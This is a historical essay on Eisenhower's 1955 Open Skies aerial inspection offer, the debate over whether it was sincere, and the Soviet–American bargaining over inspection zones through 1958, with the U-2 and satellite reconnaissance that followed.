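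Rockefeller was not part of the delegation at Geneva. He waited in Paris with some of his staff, close enough to join the summit if the subject came up. While there, he won over Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Robert Anderson, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Their support mattered because Eisenhower would have found the offer much harder to make if the military had objected to Soviet planes photographing American bases.

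### The decision of 20 July

Eisenhower had made up his mind before his advisers met. At breakfast on 20 July he told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that he would agree to mutual overflights of the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955). He did not think the Americans would lose anything by it, since he believed the Russians already knew where American installations were. He pointed out that the government's own published history of the atomic bomb contained a plan of Hanford, one of the sites that made the bomb's material, and called it "a perfect bomber's map". Dulles raised the practical difficulty that Soviet observers might see military exercises, but Eisenhower said he would just as soon let them watch.

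Eden and Harold Macmillan, his foreign secretary, heard the idea a day before the speech, though not as a firm proposal. Macmillan was more immediately worried about the Soviet slogan "Ban the Bomb", which he expected to do well in world opinion. The group agreed to answer it by pointing out how weak the Soviet inspection plans were.

Rockefeller and Stassen reached Geneva from Paris at nine that morning, and the decisive meeting with the president took place that evening. Boulden writes that Dulles changed his mind because the idea offered "drama and substance" and carried no risk for the United States. Radford and the others were already in favour, so the group agreed quickly.

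The telegram Dulles drafted the same day to tell Washington about the plan is some of the best evidence of how he saw it. He wrote that the president might refer to aerial photography and offer to let Soviet aircraft photograph the United States in return for the same right. Dulles called this a "challenge" whose "spectacular appearance" might deprive Moscow of the advantage it got from "ban the bomb". He added that American military advisers expected to gain more information than the Soviet side would, and that Radford was enthusiastic.

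Dulles also wanted the offer to look improvised. He ruled out coordinating with the British and French beforehand, except perhaps for a word from Eisenhower just before the session. He also insisted that nobody in Washington hint that the move was "premeditated and prearranged". He allowed officials to tell two or three trusted leaders in Congress, so they could express approval if the president went ahead. The State Department spoke to seven leaders and foresaw no difficulties, but its reply left Washington only after that afternoon's session in Geneva had begun.

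### The speech and the two Soviet answers

Eisenhower had already raised inspection on 18 July, when he suggested in his opening speech that disarmament might best begin with dependable ways to inspect military establishments, so that there could be "no frightful surprises". Bulganin presided over the session on 21 July. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he first put forward a new Soviet proposal for a treaty in which the states of the two alliances would promise not to use force against one another. The British proposed joint inspection of the forces facing each other in Europe. The French suggested cuts in military spending, with the savings going to poorer countries.

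Eisenhower read part of his statement from a prepared text. Before making the offer, he told the delegates that he had been "searching my heart and mind" for something that would convince everyone of American sincerity. Dulles's telegram casts doubt on that remark, because Eisenhower's advisers had agreed on the proposal the night before and arranged for it to look spontaneous. The staging alone is weak evidence that the offer was insincere, since governments often conceal a serious proposal until they make it, and secrecy also kept the Soviet delegation from preparing a reply.

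Eisenhower recalled Bulganin saying that the proposal seemed to have real merit and that the Soviet side would study it at once. Eisenhower was hopeful partly because he thought the scheme might remove one Soviet objection to inspection. It would keep inspectors apart from the Soviet population, so they could not spread political ideas.

Khrushchev ended that hope at the buffet an hour or two later. Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, recorded Khrushchev's "conviction that the President was sincere in his proposition", but in Eisenhower's memoir, Khrushchev calls the proposal "a bald espionage plot".

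The State Department's editors regard the two accounts as essentially alike, but the accounts differ on who would gain from the flights. In Bohlen's note, Khrushchev complains that the flights would help the intelligence services of both countries, while in the memoir he accuses the United States of plotting against the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower also described the conversation a week later to the National Security Council (1955), the president's committee of senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. This time he said Khrushchev had called the proposal impractical and "primarily a propaganda move". The day after the conversation, he said, Khrushchev told a group that some people at conferences make proposals they know others will reject, purely for propaganda. Eisenhower looked straight at him and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the president.

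Khrushchev's compliment in Bohlen's note may therefore have been little more than politeness. His view of Eisenhower's motives is uncertain, but he clearly considered it normal in summit diplomacy to make proposals that were meant to be refused.

### The evidence for calculation

In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, Trachtenberg bases his case on Eisenhower's remarks about American advantage, the general expectation that Moscow would refuse, Dulles's attitude to arms control, and a remark by General Curtis LeMay, the commander of Strategic Air Command.

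Trachtenberg quotes Eisenhower as wanting to propose something "that we can do in our own advantage" and as saying that overflights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". He cites both phrases, along with the expectation of refusal, in one footnote that lists four meetings between 1955 and 1960. He doesn't match the phrases to meetings, and a remark from 1960 might be hindsight. One of the four meetings is the breakfast with Eden, but neither phrase appears in the record of it. Trachtenberg dates another to 20 July 1957, but the page he cites falls among the State Department's papers for 20 July 1955. The year is almost certainly a slip, and the meeting may well be the one at which Eisenhower and his advisers decided to make the offer.

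The point is well supported in any case, because Dulles also wrote in his telegram that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union. But it would get this advantage only if Moscow accepted, so the simplest explanation for Radford's enthusiasm is that he hoped Moscow would.

There is plenty of evidence that people expected a refusal, though some of it is guesswork. The *Chicago Tribune* wrote in an editorial, reprinted in Time's *IKE'S PROPOSAL*, that Eisenhower had put the plan forward "not to be accepted but to be rejected" and was trying to prove Russian insincerity by demonstrating American insincerity. The *Tribune* had no inside knowledge. It also believed the flights would give Soviet planners exactly what they needed for a surprise attack, the opposite of what Eisenhower's military advisers thought. Dulles's telegram is stronger evidence. In it he discussed how the offer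 would look and how Congress should respond, but he gave no instructions for what to do if the Soviets accepted.

Trachtenberg's claim that Dulles regarded arms control largely as public relations is well supported, and the telegram's concern with "ban the bomb" fits it. But the documents he cites run from January 1954 to July 1958, and most of them concern arms control in general. Dulles could have had a low opinion of disarmament talks and still made an exception for a proposal that would bring in valuable photographs.

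LeMay said he could mount a surprise attack on Russia "no matter how much overflight was going on". This is a serious objection to the plan's stated purpose, because if even the American bomber commander thought he could evade the system, Soviet leaders had little reason to feel safer under it. But the remark is weak evidence of motive in July. Trachtenberg's source is the record of a telephone call on 30 September, ten weeks after the speech, and nothing in it shows that Eisenhower had heard this opinion before he gave the speech.

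Less familiar evidence supports the same conclusion as Trachtenberg's. In his speech Eisenhower also asked the four governments to instruct the UN disarmament subcommittee to put the study of inspection first. Within two days the American delegation had dropped this request, the one practical step that might have kept work on inspection going. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the delegation had yielded to Soviet objections in order to get a sentence linking German reunification to European security into the conference's closing directive.

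Rockefeller's later work also suggests that he saw the offer as a tool of psychological strategy. In August he invited a second group of experts, including Millikan and Henry Kissinger, to study the subject. Their report, *Psychological Aspects of United States Strategy* (Anderson et al., 1955), recommended constant pressure on the Soviet bloc to expose "the insincerity of their intentions and tactics". By December the American government was running a campaign for Open Skies that included an exhibition in New York.

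### The evidence that Eisenhower meant it

The breakfast with Eden is important here because Eisenhower was speaking privately to an ally, before the decision, and had nothing to gain from pretending. The reason he gave, that the United States had few secrets left for an aerial camera to find, makes sense on its own terms.

Eisenhower was also willing to bargain, at least by his own account. He told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had asked him at the buffet to accept the Soviet plan of 10 May for observers on the ground. Eisenhower said he had offered to accept it if the Soviet side accepted his, and that Khrushchev "ran out" without replying. Bohlen's note of the conversation does not include this exchange, so it rests on Eisenhower's word. But he also told the council that the United States should keep pressing its proposal even if this meant accepting some of the Soviet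 ideas.

Dulles's behaviour at that meeting is harder to reconcile with pure public relations. The publicity had already succeeded, and he told the council that the summit had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. Yet he urged his colleagues not to follow up the plan "as if it were a propaganda stunt". He wanted to send Moscow a note with further details and to avoid criticising it for at least a month. Perhaps he thought that a campaign would work better if it looked serious. But he also told the council that the plan could prevent nuclear war by making surprise impossible, and in a secret meeting he had no need to persuade the president's advisers of a theory he did not believe.

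Dulles also told the council that the Soviet government had announced during the summit that it would join the planned International Atomic Energy Agency, the atomic pool it had at first denounced. His colleagues thus had a recent example of the Soviets reversing a refusal.

The later offers support this reading up to a point. The United States gave the UN an outline plan in August 1955 and returned to aerial inspection several times over the next three years. In May 1960, at the summit that collapsed over the U-2, Eisenhower said he would ask the UN to set up its own aerial surveillance to detect preparations for attack. He said he had meant to bring this plan to the conference anyway, but he was defending himself over a spy flight and had an obvious motive for saying so. Repeating the offer for five years suggests a real attachment to the idea, although a government may also repeat a proposal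 because it embarrasses a rival.

Historians who have examined much more of the archive still disagree. By praising Appleby's dissertation, Trachtenberg concedes that a careful reader of the documents can reach a different conclusion from his.

Eisenhower would probably have gone through with the flights if Khrushchev had agreed. He had said so in private, his senior military adviser was in favour, and the United States stood to gain information it badly wanted. Most of the people around him probably expected a refusal and had thought carefully about how to benefit from one. They had asked whether the plan was safe for the United States and how it would look to the world. A month earlier, Taquey had urged them to prepare concessions, but there is little sign that anyone had asked what would make the plan acceptable to Moscow, apart from Eisenhower's thought about keeping inspectors away from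 the population.

### Was it cover for spy planes or satellites?

Since Eisenhower was already planning to photograph the Soviet Union, the offer might have served as cover for secret reconnaissance. The dates make this possible. According to Hall, Eisenhower approved the U-2 on 24 November 1954, and the aircraft first flew in early August 1955, about two weeks after the speech. Soviet acceptance would have made flights over the country legal, and a refusal would have let Eisenhower say, if the U-2 flights were ever discovered, that he had first asked for permission.

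Boulden finds no evidence that the offer was meant as cover for the U-2. It would also have been poor cover, because the CIA hoped that Soviet air defences would not notice or reach its aircraft, and a presidential speech about aerial photography would probably have made Soviet leaders more alert to overflights. The U-2 plausibly did make a Soviet refusal matter less to Eisenhower, since he knew that another source of photographs was on its way.

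With satellites, the government did use an innocent programme as cover. In February 1955 the Killian panel recommended launching a small scientific satellite to establish that any country's spacecraft may pass over any other country. Reconnaissance satellites could then rely on the precedent. The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* traces this idea, known as freedom of space, to Richard Bissell, the CIA official who ran the U-2 programme. The article draws on a full copy of the policy paper that followed, which justified the scientific satellite partly by "intelligence purposes". Censors had removed the link to intelligence from the version that earlier historians used.

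Rockefeller, who brought Open Skies to Eisenhower, had also advised on the satellite that spring. An annex to the National Security Council's policy paper, *U. S. Scientific Satellite Program*, sets out his views. He would have seen that both the satellite and Open Skies concerned the right to fly over Soviet territory.

That is evidence of opportunity, but nobody has produced a document in which an official describes Open Skies as preparation for satellites. The two ideas also rest on opposite legal claims. Under freedom of space, a state needs no permission to pass overhead at great height, whereas Eisenhower was asking for permission. Khrushchev's refusal might have encouraged Moscow to treat any unapproved photography from above as a violation, so the offer was a risky way to prepare for satellites, if that was its purpose.

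### A principle and a few paragraphs

Whatever Eisenhower intended, his offer gave Khrushchev few specific terms to accept. It takes up fewer than 200 words of the speech. It specified only that the two countries would exchange blueprints, allow each other's flights, and provide facilities for each other's crews, who could take as many pictures as they liked and carry them home to study.

Eisenhower did not say how many aircraft would fly, how often, from which airfields or with what cameras. He also did not say whether the host country could put its own officers on board, or what would happen if it closed an area for safety. He did not define "blueprint" or say whether the arrangement covered American bases abroad. In the speech, he treated the inspection system as still needing study and testing, and the panel had likewise written that the system's feasibility was unknown.

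Eisenhower's own advisers were still working out the basics a week later. At the National Security Council on 28 July, Stassen said that officials should make clear that the two countries would not exchange nuclear weapon designs, and Eisenhower agreed that of course they would not. Senator William Knowland, one of the leaders whom the State Department had consulted on the morning of the speech, now imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs on the United States during their "peaceful" flights. Dulles answered that he thought the scheme might need relatively few aircraft. The plan didn't specify a number, so neither man could use it to settle the point.

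Haste explains the lack of detail about as well as insincerity does, though the missing detail is sometimes taken as proof that the offer was a stunt. Eisenhower's advisers had agreed on the proposal less than a day before he made it, and Dulles had demanded secrecy, so only a few officials could work on it. The lack of detail does show that nobody in Geneva was ready for Bulganin's mild answer to turn into an acceptance. Stassen told the council that his task force was already developing the plan. The United States presented an outline to the UN subcommittee at the end of August, more than five weeks after Khrushchev rejected the idea.

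## Could a different design have won Soviet agreement in the 1950s?

Khrushchev rejected the idea over drinks, but Soviet officials kept explaining the refusal for three years. They objected to particular features of the plan, and American officials changed several of them in response. These exchanges provide a rough test of whether the Soviets objected to this plan in particular or to any plan of its kind.

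### What Moscow objected to

Bulganin gave the first public answer on 4 August 1955, in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. Boulden quotes him as saying that aerial photography could not give the expected results, because both countries were so vast that either could conceal anything. He also complained, in the speech and again in a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September, that the plan covered only two countries and so left out American bases abroad. He wrote that he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information if every state sent its information to an international control organisation.

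Boulden thinks the Soviets objected mainly because the proposal included no disarmament. That autumn Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told his Western counterparts that Moscow might accept aerial photography in the final stage of an agreement to cut armaments and abolish atomic weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that this amounted to a refusal. Both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce the abolition of atomic weapons, so the final stage would never arrive.

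By the winter, Soviet officials were also saying that the flights would identify targets for the American air force. McDonnell concludes that the United States would indeed have used the photographs to aim nuclear weapons. This complaint is compatible with Bulganin's speech about concealment if some things are much easier to hide than others, since the flights could still find the things that were hard to hide. Eisenhower had told Zhukov over lunch on 20 July that no inspector could find 500 hidden atomic bombs, but that nobody could hide a large airfield or a missile factory. The flights might therefore have identified targets for the United States without showing whether the Soviet Union had given up its atomic bombs.

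These were public arguments, and the real motives may have been different. Jones's explanation, that the Soviets feared exposing their weakness, is plausible because a government that is weaker than its enemies think is safer while they remain uncertain. Jones presents this as something historians now know, but his short essay cites no Soviet document for it. Boulden and McDonnell work mainly from speeches, letters and American notes of conversations. Minutes of the Soviet leaders' own discussions would be much better evidence. Without them, it is hard to separate the fear of exposing weakness from the fear of targeting, since a weak country also has more to fear from an enemy who knows where its bases are.

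At the lunch on 20 July, Eisenhower privately asked Zhukov, then the Soviet defence minister, whether inspection of large installations would be politically possible in the Soviet Union. Zhukov said that it would be entirely possible and that he agreed in principle. Eisenhower had not mentioned aircraft. The next evening, after Khrushchev had condemned the flights, Zhukov said that as a military man he agreed with Khrushchev, though McDonnell thinks he probably had little choice. The exchange at lunch is only slight evidence, since Zhukov may just have been polite to an old comrade, but he evidently did not regard inspection as unthinkable.

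Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested another motive, which was that the photographs would have shown the Soviet forced-labour camps. This was a guess.

### The plan on paper

The United States gave the UN Disarmament Subcommittee (the four Geneva powers and Canada) an outline of the plan on 30 August 1955 that filled some of the gaps in Eisenhower's speech. It defined "blueprints" as the identity, strength, command structure and location of all major land, sea and air forces, including reserves, and a complete list of military plants and installations. The two sides would exchange similar kinds of information simultaneously, on a schedule, so that neither could collect the other's secrets and then stop. Observers could make spot checks immediately.

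Each country would fly its own aircraft, as often as it liked, with a representative of the host country on board. The outline also included the ground observers that Moscow had proposed in May. The observers could investigate anything odd in the photographs, and the aircraft could check their reports. In October, Eisenhower repeated in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955) that he could accept the Soviet ground teams. By then the United States had also offered to extend the plan to bases overseas.

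White House staff later worked out further details, which Boulden takes from a September 1957 fact sheet. The host country could search each aircraft for weapons, perhaps with radiation detectors, and follow it with an armed plane. If the aircraft left its agreed route, the host could force it to land. These rules would have dealt with Senator Knowland's fear of bombers disguised as inspection planes.

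American experts also estimated how much work the flights would involve. Stassen told a Senate committee in January 1956 that in good weather two jets could photograph a strip 490 miles wide and 2,700 miles long, about 1.3 million square miles, in two hours. At that rate, the pair could cover an area as large as the Soviet Union, about 8.6 million square miles, in some 13 hours of flying. Stassen nevertheless allowed six months for a complete survey of either country, presumably to account for cloud, closer photographs of particular sites and the work of studying the film.

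Walter Levison of Boston University assumed that a search of the whole territory would yield 225,000 photographs and estimated that 50 skilled interpreters could reasonably examine them in 30 days. Each interpreter would have to study 150 photographs a day, which leaves 3 minutes and 12 seconds for each one in an eight-hour day without breaks. To notice a change, an interpreter would also have to find earlier pictures of the same place, and Levison warned that someone still had to develop the equipment for indexing and retrieving them.

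Bulganin was therefore wrong if he meant that the Soviet Union was too big to photograph. But a survey whose photographs took a month to interpret could only show where the bases were. Warning of an attack prepared in a week would have required repeated flights over known airfields and observers on the ground.

Concealment was a more serious problem and would soon get worse. Levison compared finding a finished underground missile site to spotting manhole covers from 50,000 feet, and thought ground inspectors would be even less useful against such sites. If inspection began before the sites existed, aircraft could see them being built. The plan would therefore lose much of its value if the two governments spent several years arguing about it.

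### The missing incentive

Better procedures could not satisfy a government that objected to inspection without disarmament. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, thought this was the main flaw in the American approach. In a passage from *Danger and Survival* that Boulden quotes, he writes that he found no evidence that anyone involved had looked for a "balancing incentive" for Soviet agreement. American officials reasoned that no arms agreement could be reliable without inspection, so they did not think they needed to offer anything in return for it. Bundy accepts that Moscow also had an interest in the flights, because a frightened and ignorant United States might react dangerously. But he thinks that leaders who had only recently emerged from Stalin's shadow would naturally notice first that the proposal was one-sided.

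This is a strong criticism of the Geneva offer. Eisenhower's later concessions do not really answer it, because the ground teams were a Soviet idea and including overseas bases only removed an unfairness. Neither gave Moscow anything comparable to what the United States would gain from photographs of the Soviet interior.

It is less convincing as an account of the following year, because by then Washington knew what Moscow wanted. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Western governments proposed in 1952 that the United States, the Soviet Union and China each limit their armed forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men, believing that Moscow would never accept. In May 1955 Moscow accepted 1.5 million. The United States then withdrew its support for the figure, because a cut of that size would have meant abandoning many of its overseas bases, including those that supported NATO, or leaving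 them nearly empty. The Soviet side refused to discuss aerial inspection until the two countries had agreed on a force level.

Disarmament was a possible incentive, but the United States thought it too great a concession. Its departments could not agree on how far to disarm once inspection was working. In March 1956 it offered a ceiling of 2.5 million men, which would have cut its forces by about 14 percent. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, accepted this figure in July, but only as a first step towards 1.5 million.

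America's allies made its position harder to defend. Britain and France had spent years narrowing their differences with Moscow over force reductions, and their voters wanted actual disarmament. In late summer 1955, Stassen would discuss almost nothing in the subcommittee except Eisenhower's plan. Canada supported the plan, and its delegate, Paul Martin, argued that a partial answer was better than none. But the French delegate, Jules Moch, said publicly in 1956 that aerial inspection sometimes had little value and would miss well-camouflaged rocket sites. In the view of Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet officials hardened their refusals as they saw how little enthusiasm the plan aroused.

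In July 1956 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, stopped insisting that aerial inspection come before any disarmament. It could now accompany disarmament or even follow some of the early steps. One magazine judged that six months earlier this would have brought the United States very close to the Soviet position. But by July the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was calling the flights "notorious" and denying that they had anything to do with disarmament.

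### Smaller areas

The American government had also begun to offer inspection of less territory. In March 1956 it proposed that each side open a test area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles. Each area would contain no sensitive installations but would include a naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit for the other side to inspect.

Boulden thinks this proposal may have pointed to a solution, because it matched the two areas by the forces inside them. Later negotiators compared zones by size and repeatedly found that equal areas could differ greatly in military importance. The experiment would also have revealed very little, since even 30,000 square miles was only about a third of one percent of Soviet territory. Gromyko still rejected the proposal, arguing that it separated control from any practical measure of disarmament.

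The Soviet position first shifted significantly on 17 November 1956, less than two weeks after Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary. Bulganin offered to consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances. According to *RUSSIA CALLS FOR NEW ARMS TALKS*, a contemporary report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, the package also included a non-aggression pact between the alliances and cuts in the armed forces of the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million men within two years.

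Moscow would have given up little secrecy under the offer. The territory within 800 kilometres east of the border between the two German states ends roughly at the Soviet frontier, while the same distance west covers West Germany, the Low Countries and much of France. The Soviet government was proposing to open its allies' territory in return for a view of NATO's. Still, it had now accepted aerial photography of military forces before the final stage of disarmament.

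### Equal areas and unequal shares

The United States responded on 9 April 1957 by proposing two zones. One joined Alaska to part of the Soviet Far East. The other covered Europe from 5 to 30 degrees east, roughly from Amsterdam almost to Leningrad and Kiev, and extended from 45 degrees north, near the latitude of Turin, towards the North Pole. The Soviet complaint that this zone favoured NATO was reasonable, because at the latitude of Berlin it extended about three times as far east of the dividing line as west of it.

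On 30 April, Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate at the London talks, made a counteroffer that moved the European zone westward, cut off its northern part, and greatly enlarged the Far Eastern zone. Papers Past's *RUSSIAN PLAN*, another newspaper report from the time, noted that the Soviet Union was at last willing to open part of its own territory. The two halves of the enlarged zone were almost the same size, as the table shows.

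| | Soviet half | American half |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Siberia east of about Lake Baikal, with Kamchatka and Sakhalin | Alaska and the western United States |
| Area | 7,129,000 sq km | 7,063,000 sq km |
| Share of the country | 32 percent | 77 percent |
| Known military interest | A staging area for bombers, with few based there permanently | Nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant, large air bases and aircraft factories |

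The percentages come from the American reply, *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, which Stassen gave to Zorin. Stassen objected that the Soviet half was less developed and held fewer forces. The two sides disagreed partly because the Soviet Union was more than twice as large as the United States, so they could open equal areas or equal shares of their territory, but not both. Stassen proposed counting allies' territory as well. If Canada contributed land on the American side, the total areas could match while the two superpowers opened similar percentages of their own territory.

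American officials told reporters that eastern Siberia might be largely empty of military installations, according to Papers Past's *SOVIET OFFER ON ARMS*. The CIA took the offer more seriously. Its *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April*, a draft written on 6 May 1957, judged the European strip almost worthless for warning of an attack on the United States. But it found that Soviet bombers, with their limited range, probably needed the area east of Lake Baikal for an effective surprise attack. Without it, they would have fewer routes to the United States, and American air defences would have an easier job.

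The CIA cautioned, however, that few long-range bombers were permanently based in the region and that Soviet commanders could move others in or out at short notice. The zone's value for warning would depend on how often inspectors could fly, which the Soviet offer did not specify. Even so, the zone addressed the danger that had led Eisenhower to propose the flights. The United States would have learned fairly little about Soviet industry and forces, but it might have had warning of bombers gathering for an attack.

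As conditions for the zone, Zorin wanted a total ban on the use of nuclear weapons and a promise that the first cut in forces, to 2.5 million men, would lead to a second, to 1.5 million. Stassen refused the ban because it would apply even if an enemy used nuclear weapons first. He was more flexible on forces, writing that if the first cut went well, the United States would look favourably on a cut to 2.1 million and hoped for further cuts to no lower than 1.7 million.

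For a few weeks the prospects for a nuclear agreement looked unusually good, and Time reported that American officials admitted for the first time to "guarded optimism". *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* later recorded that the Soviet Union agreed on 7 June to inspection stations on its territory to monitor a suspension of nuclear tests. This is some of the best evidence that Moscow did not reject inspection out of hand. Stations built to detect explosions would reveal far less than aircraft free to photograph everything, and they were tied to a test suspension that the Soviet government wanted.

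### The linked package of August 1957

The American position became less flexible over the summer. Stassen's critics in Washington questioned whether he had permission for everything he was offering. In June the government set out new instructions in the *Department of State Position Paper*. American negotiators were to begin by asking for inspection of all Soviet territory, in return for inspection of all of the United States and, if Canada agreed, all of Canada. If Moscow refused, they could accept a smaller zone, mainly the Arctic, Alaska, Kamchatka and far northeastern Siberia.

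This smaller zone left out most of the Siberian territory that Moscow had just offered. To include that territory, the United States would have had to open more of its own, and the instructions forbade negotiators to propose such an exchange without a new decision in Washington. The same instructions were more accommodating about forces, allowing negotiators to express the hope of eventually reaching the Soviet figure of 1.5 million men as long as they made no commitment.

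The paper also treated the European zone separately. It left the initiative to the countries whose land was involved and said that the United States did not need a European zone for a first agreement. But under the proposals that Dulles presented in London on 2 August, on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Canada, Moscow had to accept a European zone whether it chose to open all of North America and the Soviet Union or only the Arctic. The largest proposed European zone would have run from Ireland to the Urals. Dulles had consulted the NATO allies in June and July, and their concerns probably explain this requirement, at least in part.

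On 29 August the four governments went further and declared every provision of their disarmament plan inseparable from the rest. The inspection zones now depended on agreement about nuclear tests, the production of bomb material and force levels. A dispute over one item could therefore hold up all the others, although linking subjects can help negotiators trade when each side cares most about a different one.

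Zorin's first reaction was cool. According to Papers Past's *WEST'S PLAN ON ARMS*, he asked what the point was of inspecting an Arctic where nobody lived. In its formal answer of 27 August, the Soviet Union called the proposals a trick. It described flights over the whole country as reconnaissance for an aggressive war, and said the Arctic was too barren for flights there to help with disarmament or prevent an attack. Moscow's own proposal in April had fallen between these two options.

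The subcommittee broke up without agreeing when to meet again. Boulden mentions causes besides the dispute over zones. Khrushchev had been fighting rivals for the leadership that summer, the American delegation was in disarray, and governments were turning their attention to a ban on nuclear tests.

### Ten votes to one

In the spring of 1958, the United States responded to the Soviet complaint at the UN about American bomber flights by reviving the idea of an Arctic inspection zone, covering the territory that such bombers would cross. The zone included all land north of the Arctic Circle belonging to the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Denmark and Norway, as well as Alaska, the Aleutian Islands and the Soviet Far East beyond 160 degrees east. The American resolution asked these countries only to begin technical discussions.

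This version addressed several earlier objections. It had no link to Europe, left out the question of Germany, and applied to the flights that Moscow had called a provocation. The UN secretary-general, unusually, spoke in its favour. On 2 May ten members of the Security Council voted for it and the Soviet Union vetoed it, repeating that the plan would do little to prevent a surprise attack and was meant for espionage.

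It still offered no disarmament, however, and it again treated the two sides equally on the map although their circumstances differed. Boulden notes that the Soviet Union had more people and more military installations in the Arctic than the United States did. When Diefenbaker wrote to Khrushchev to repeat Canada's offer to open its territory, Khrushchev replied by reminding him of the Soviet proposal for Europe. An American spokesman told reporters that the United States would not "continue to beat on a locked door" but would look for other ideas.

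Experts from ten countries, five from each side, discussed surprise attack in Geneva that November and December. The Western delegations wanted to talk only about inspection, and the Soviet side insisted on including disarmament. Moscow again offered a zone covering eastern Siberia and the western United States, but now wanted each country to photograph its own territory, with observers from the other side on board. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the experts made progress on technical questions before the talks collapsed over the same disagreement as in 1955.

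### How near they came

Boulden writes that the exchange of zones in 1957 brought agreement on an inspection system within reach, but also that a final agreement on Open Skies was never within reach. Both judgements are defensible. By June 1957 the two governments had each offered to open some of their territory to the other's aircraft, had accepted the same first ceiling on their forces, and had discussed monitoring stations for a test ban. But they had not agreed on any zone, and they remained far apart on the use of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them.

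In 1956, Moscow refused to open a test area covering a third of one percent of its territory, with no disarmament attached. A year later, it offered to open 32 percent as part of an agreement that included force cuts. This suggests that exposure was not the only obstacle, and that Soviet leaders were willing to trade secrecy but cared a great deal about what they got in return. They also preferred to open places where they had little to hide, as the transparency–security trade-off would predict.

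The Soviet government may instead have attached conditions that it knew the West would refuse, as Western governments had done with their force ceilings in 1952. The European zones it proposed would also have suited its political aims, because the United States feared that they would help make the division of Germany permanent. Nobody can rule this out from public offers alone. But general hostility does not explain the record very well. In May 1955, two months before Geneva, the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the Western powers that ended the occupation of Austria, and in 1957 it made a real concession by agreeing to test-monitoring stations.

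A better inspection plan probably would not have won Soviet agreement in 1955. The American government sensibly added host-country observers, schedules for exchanging blueprints and rules for escorting aircraft, but the Soviet answer did not change. A different bargain might have had a chance in the spring of 1957. It would most likely have combined an inspection zone covering Siberia, Alaska and parts of western North America with a first cut in forces and a pause in nuclear tests. But Washington would have had to accept an uneven exchange of territory open to inspection, and Moscow to drop its demand for a ban on using nuclear weapons, and neither showed much willingness to do so.

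Even if the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed, their allies could have stopped an inspection zone in Europe. *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960* (Tal, 2008) follows a later proposal by General Lauris Norstad, NATO's military commander, for limited inspection zones in central Europe and the Arctic. Tal thinks the plan reflected a change in Eisenhower's approach, from demanding everything at once to making concessions that might bring Soviet agreement step by step. This was close to what Bundy thought had been missing in 1955. West Germany and France blocked the plan.

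## What happened to aerial inspection between 1960 and 1988

By the time West Germany and France blocked Norstad's plan, American U-2s had been photographing Soviet territory without permission for about four years. The flights began on 4 July 1956. *Aerial Reconnaissance for Verification of Arms Limitation Agreements* (Banner, Young and Hall, 1990), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that within a year they had dispelled American fears of a Soviet lead in bombers. Later flights indicated that American officials had also overestimated Soviet missile strength. The U-2s reportedly supplied "fully ninety percent" of the hard data available on Soviet military developments in those years.

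Secret flights produced much the same photographs that Eisenhower had asked for at Geneva, so he no longer needed Khrushchev's agreement to get them. But he had also claimed that Open Skies would reassure both sides, and secret flights could not do that because they gave Soviet leaders no information about American forces.

A Soviet missile brought down Powers's U-2 near Sverdlovsk on 1 May 1960, and the Paris summit broke down over the affair on 16 May. Nine days later, Eisenhower told Americans on radio and television that his 1955 offer was still open. He showed them a photograph of a naval air station in San Diego, taken from more than 70,000 feet, in which parking lines six inches wide were visible. He also repeated his plan for United Nations flights and was prepared to propose that the United States supply some of the aircraft. The photograph made a strong case for aerial inspection,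 but it also showed Soviet leaders how much the U-2 had probably seen of their own airfields.

### The talks had already stalled

Later accounts often blame the U-2 affair for the end of Open Skies. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021) says the loss of the aircraft "put an end to ideas about cooperative aerial observation". Noble recalls that the idea stalled when the Russians shot Powers down.

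The dates do not fit this account well. The Soviet Union vetoed the Arctic zone two years before the U-2 was shot down, and the conference on surprise attack broke off in December 1958. According to Boulden, the four main powers did not agree on how to continue disarmament talks until late 1959, partly because they disagreed about which other countries should take part. When the talks resumed in 1960, the participants were more interested in limiting nuclear tests. The larger disarmament proposals still included inspection zones, but the participants rarely discussed them separately. The U-2 affair wrecked a summit and gave Soviet officials a clear example of the espionage they had been complaining about, but negotiations on aerial inspection were already making little progress.

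Ballistic missiles probably did more lasting damage. Eisenhower had made his offer with bombers in mind. Missiles cut the warning time to minutes, and their launch sites, as Levison had warned, were easy to hide from the air. Even if a plane photographed a missile base, the pictures could not warn of a launch the next day. By the early 1960s, flights had lost much of their value against surprise attack, regardless of Moscow's view of them.

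### Watching from orbit

Satellites gave American intelligence the help it needed, although the government had been slow to back them. Hall writes that even Killian, whose panel had wanted a scientific satellite to set a precedent, considered a military observation satellite a "peripheral project" and did not actively support it until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

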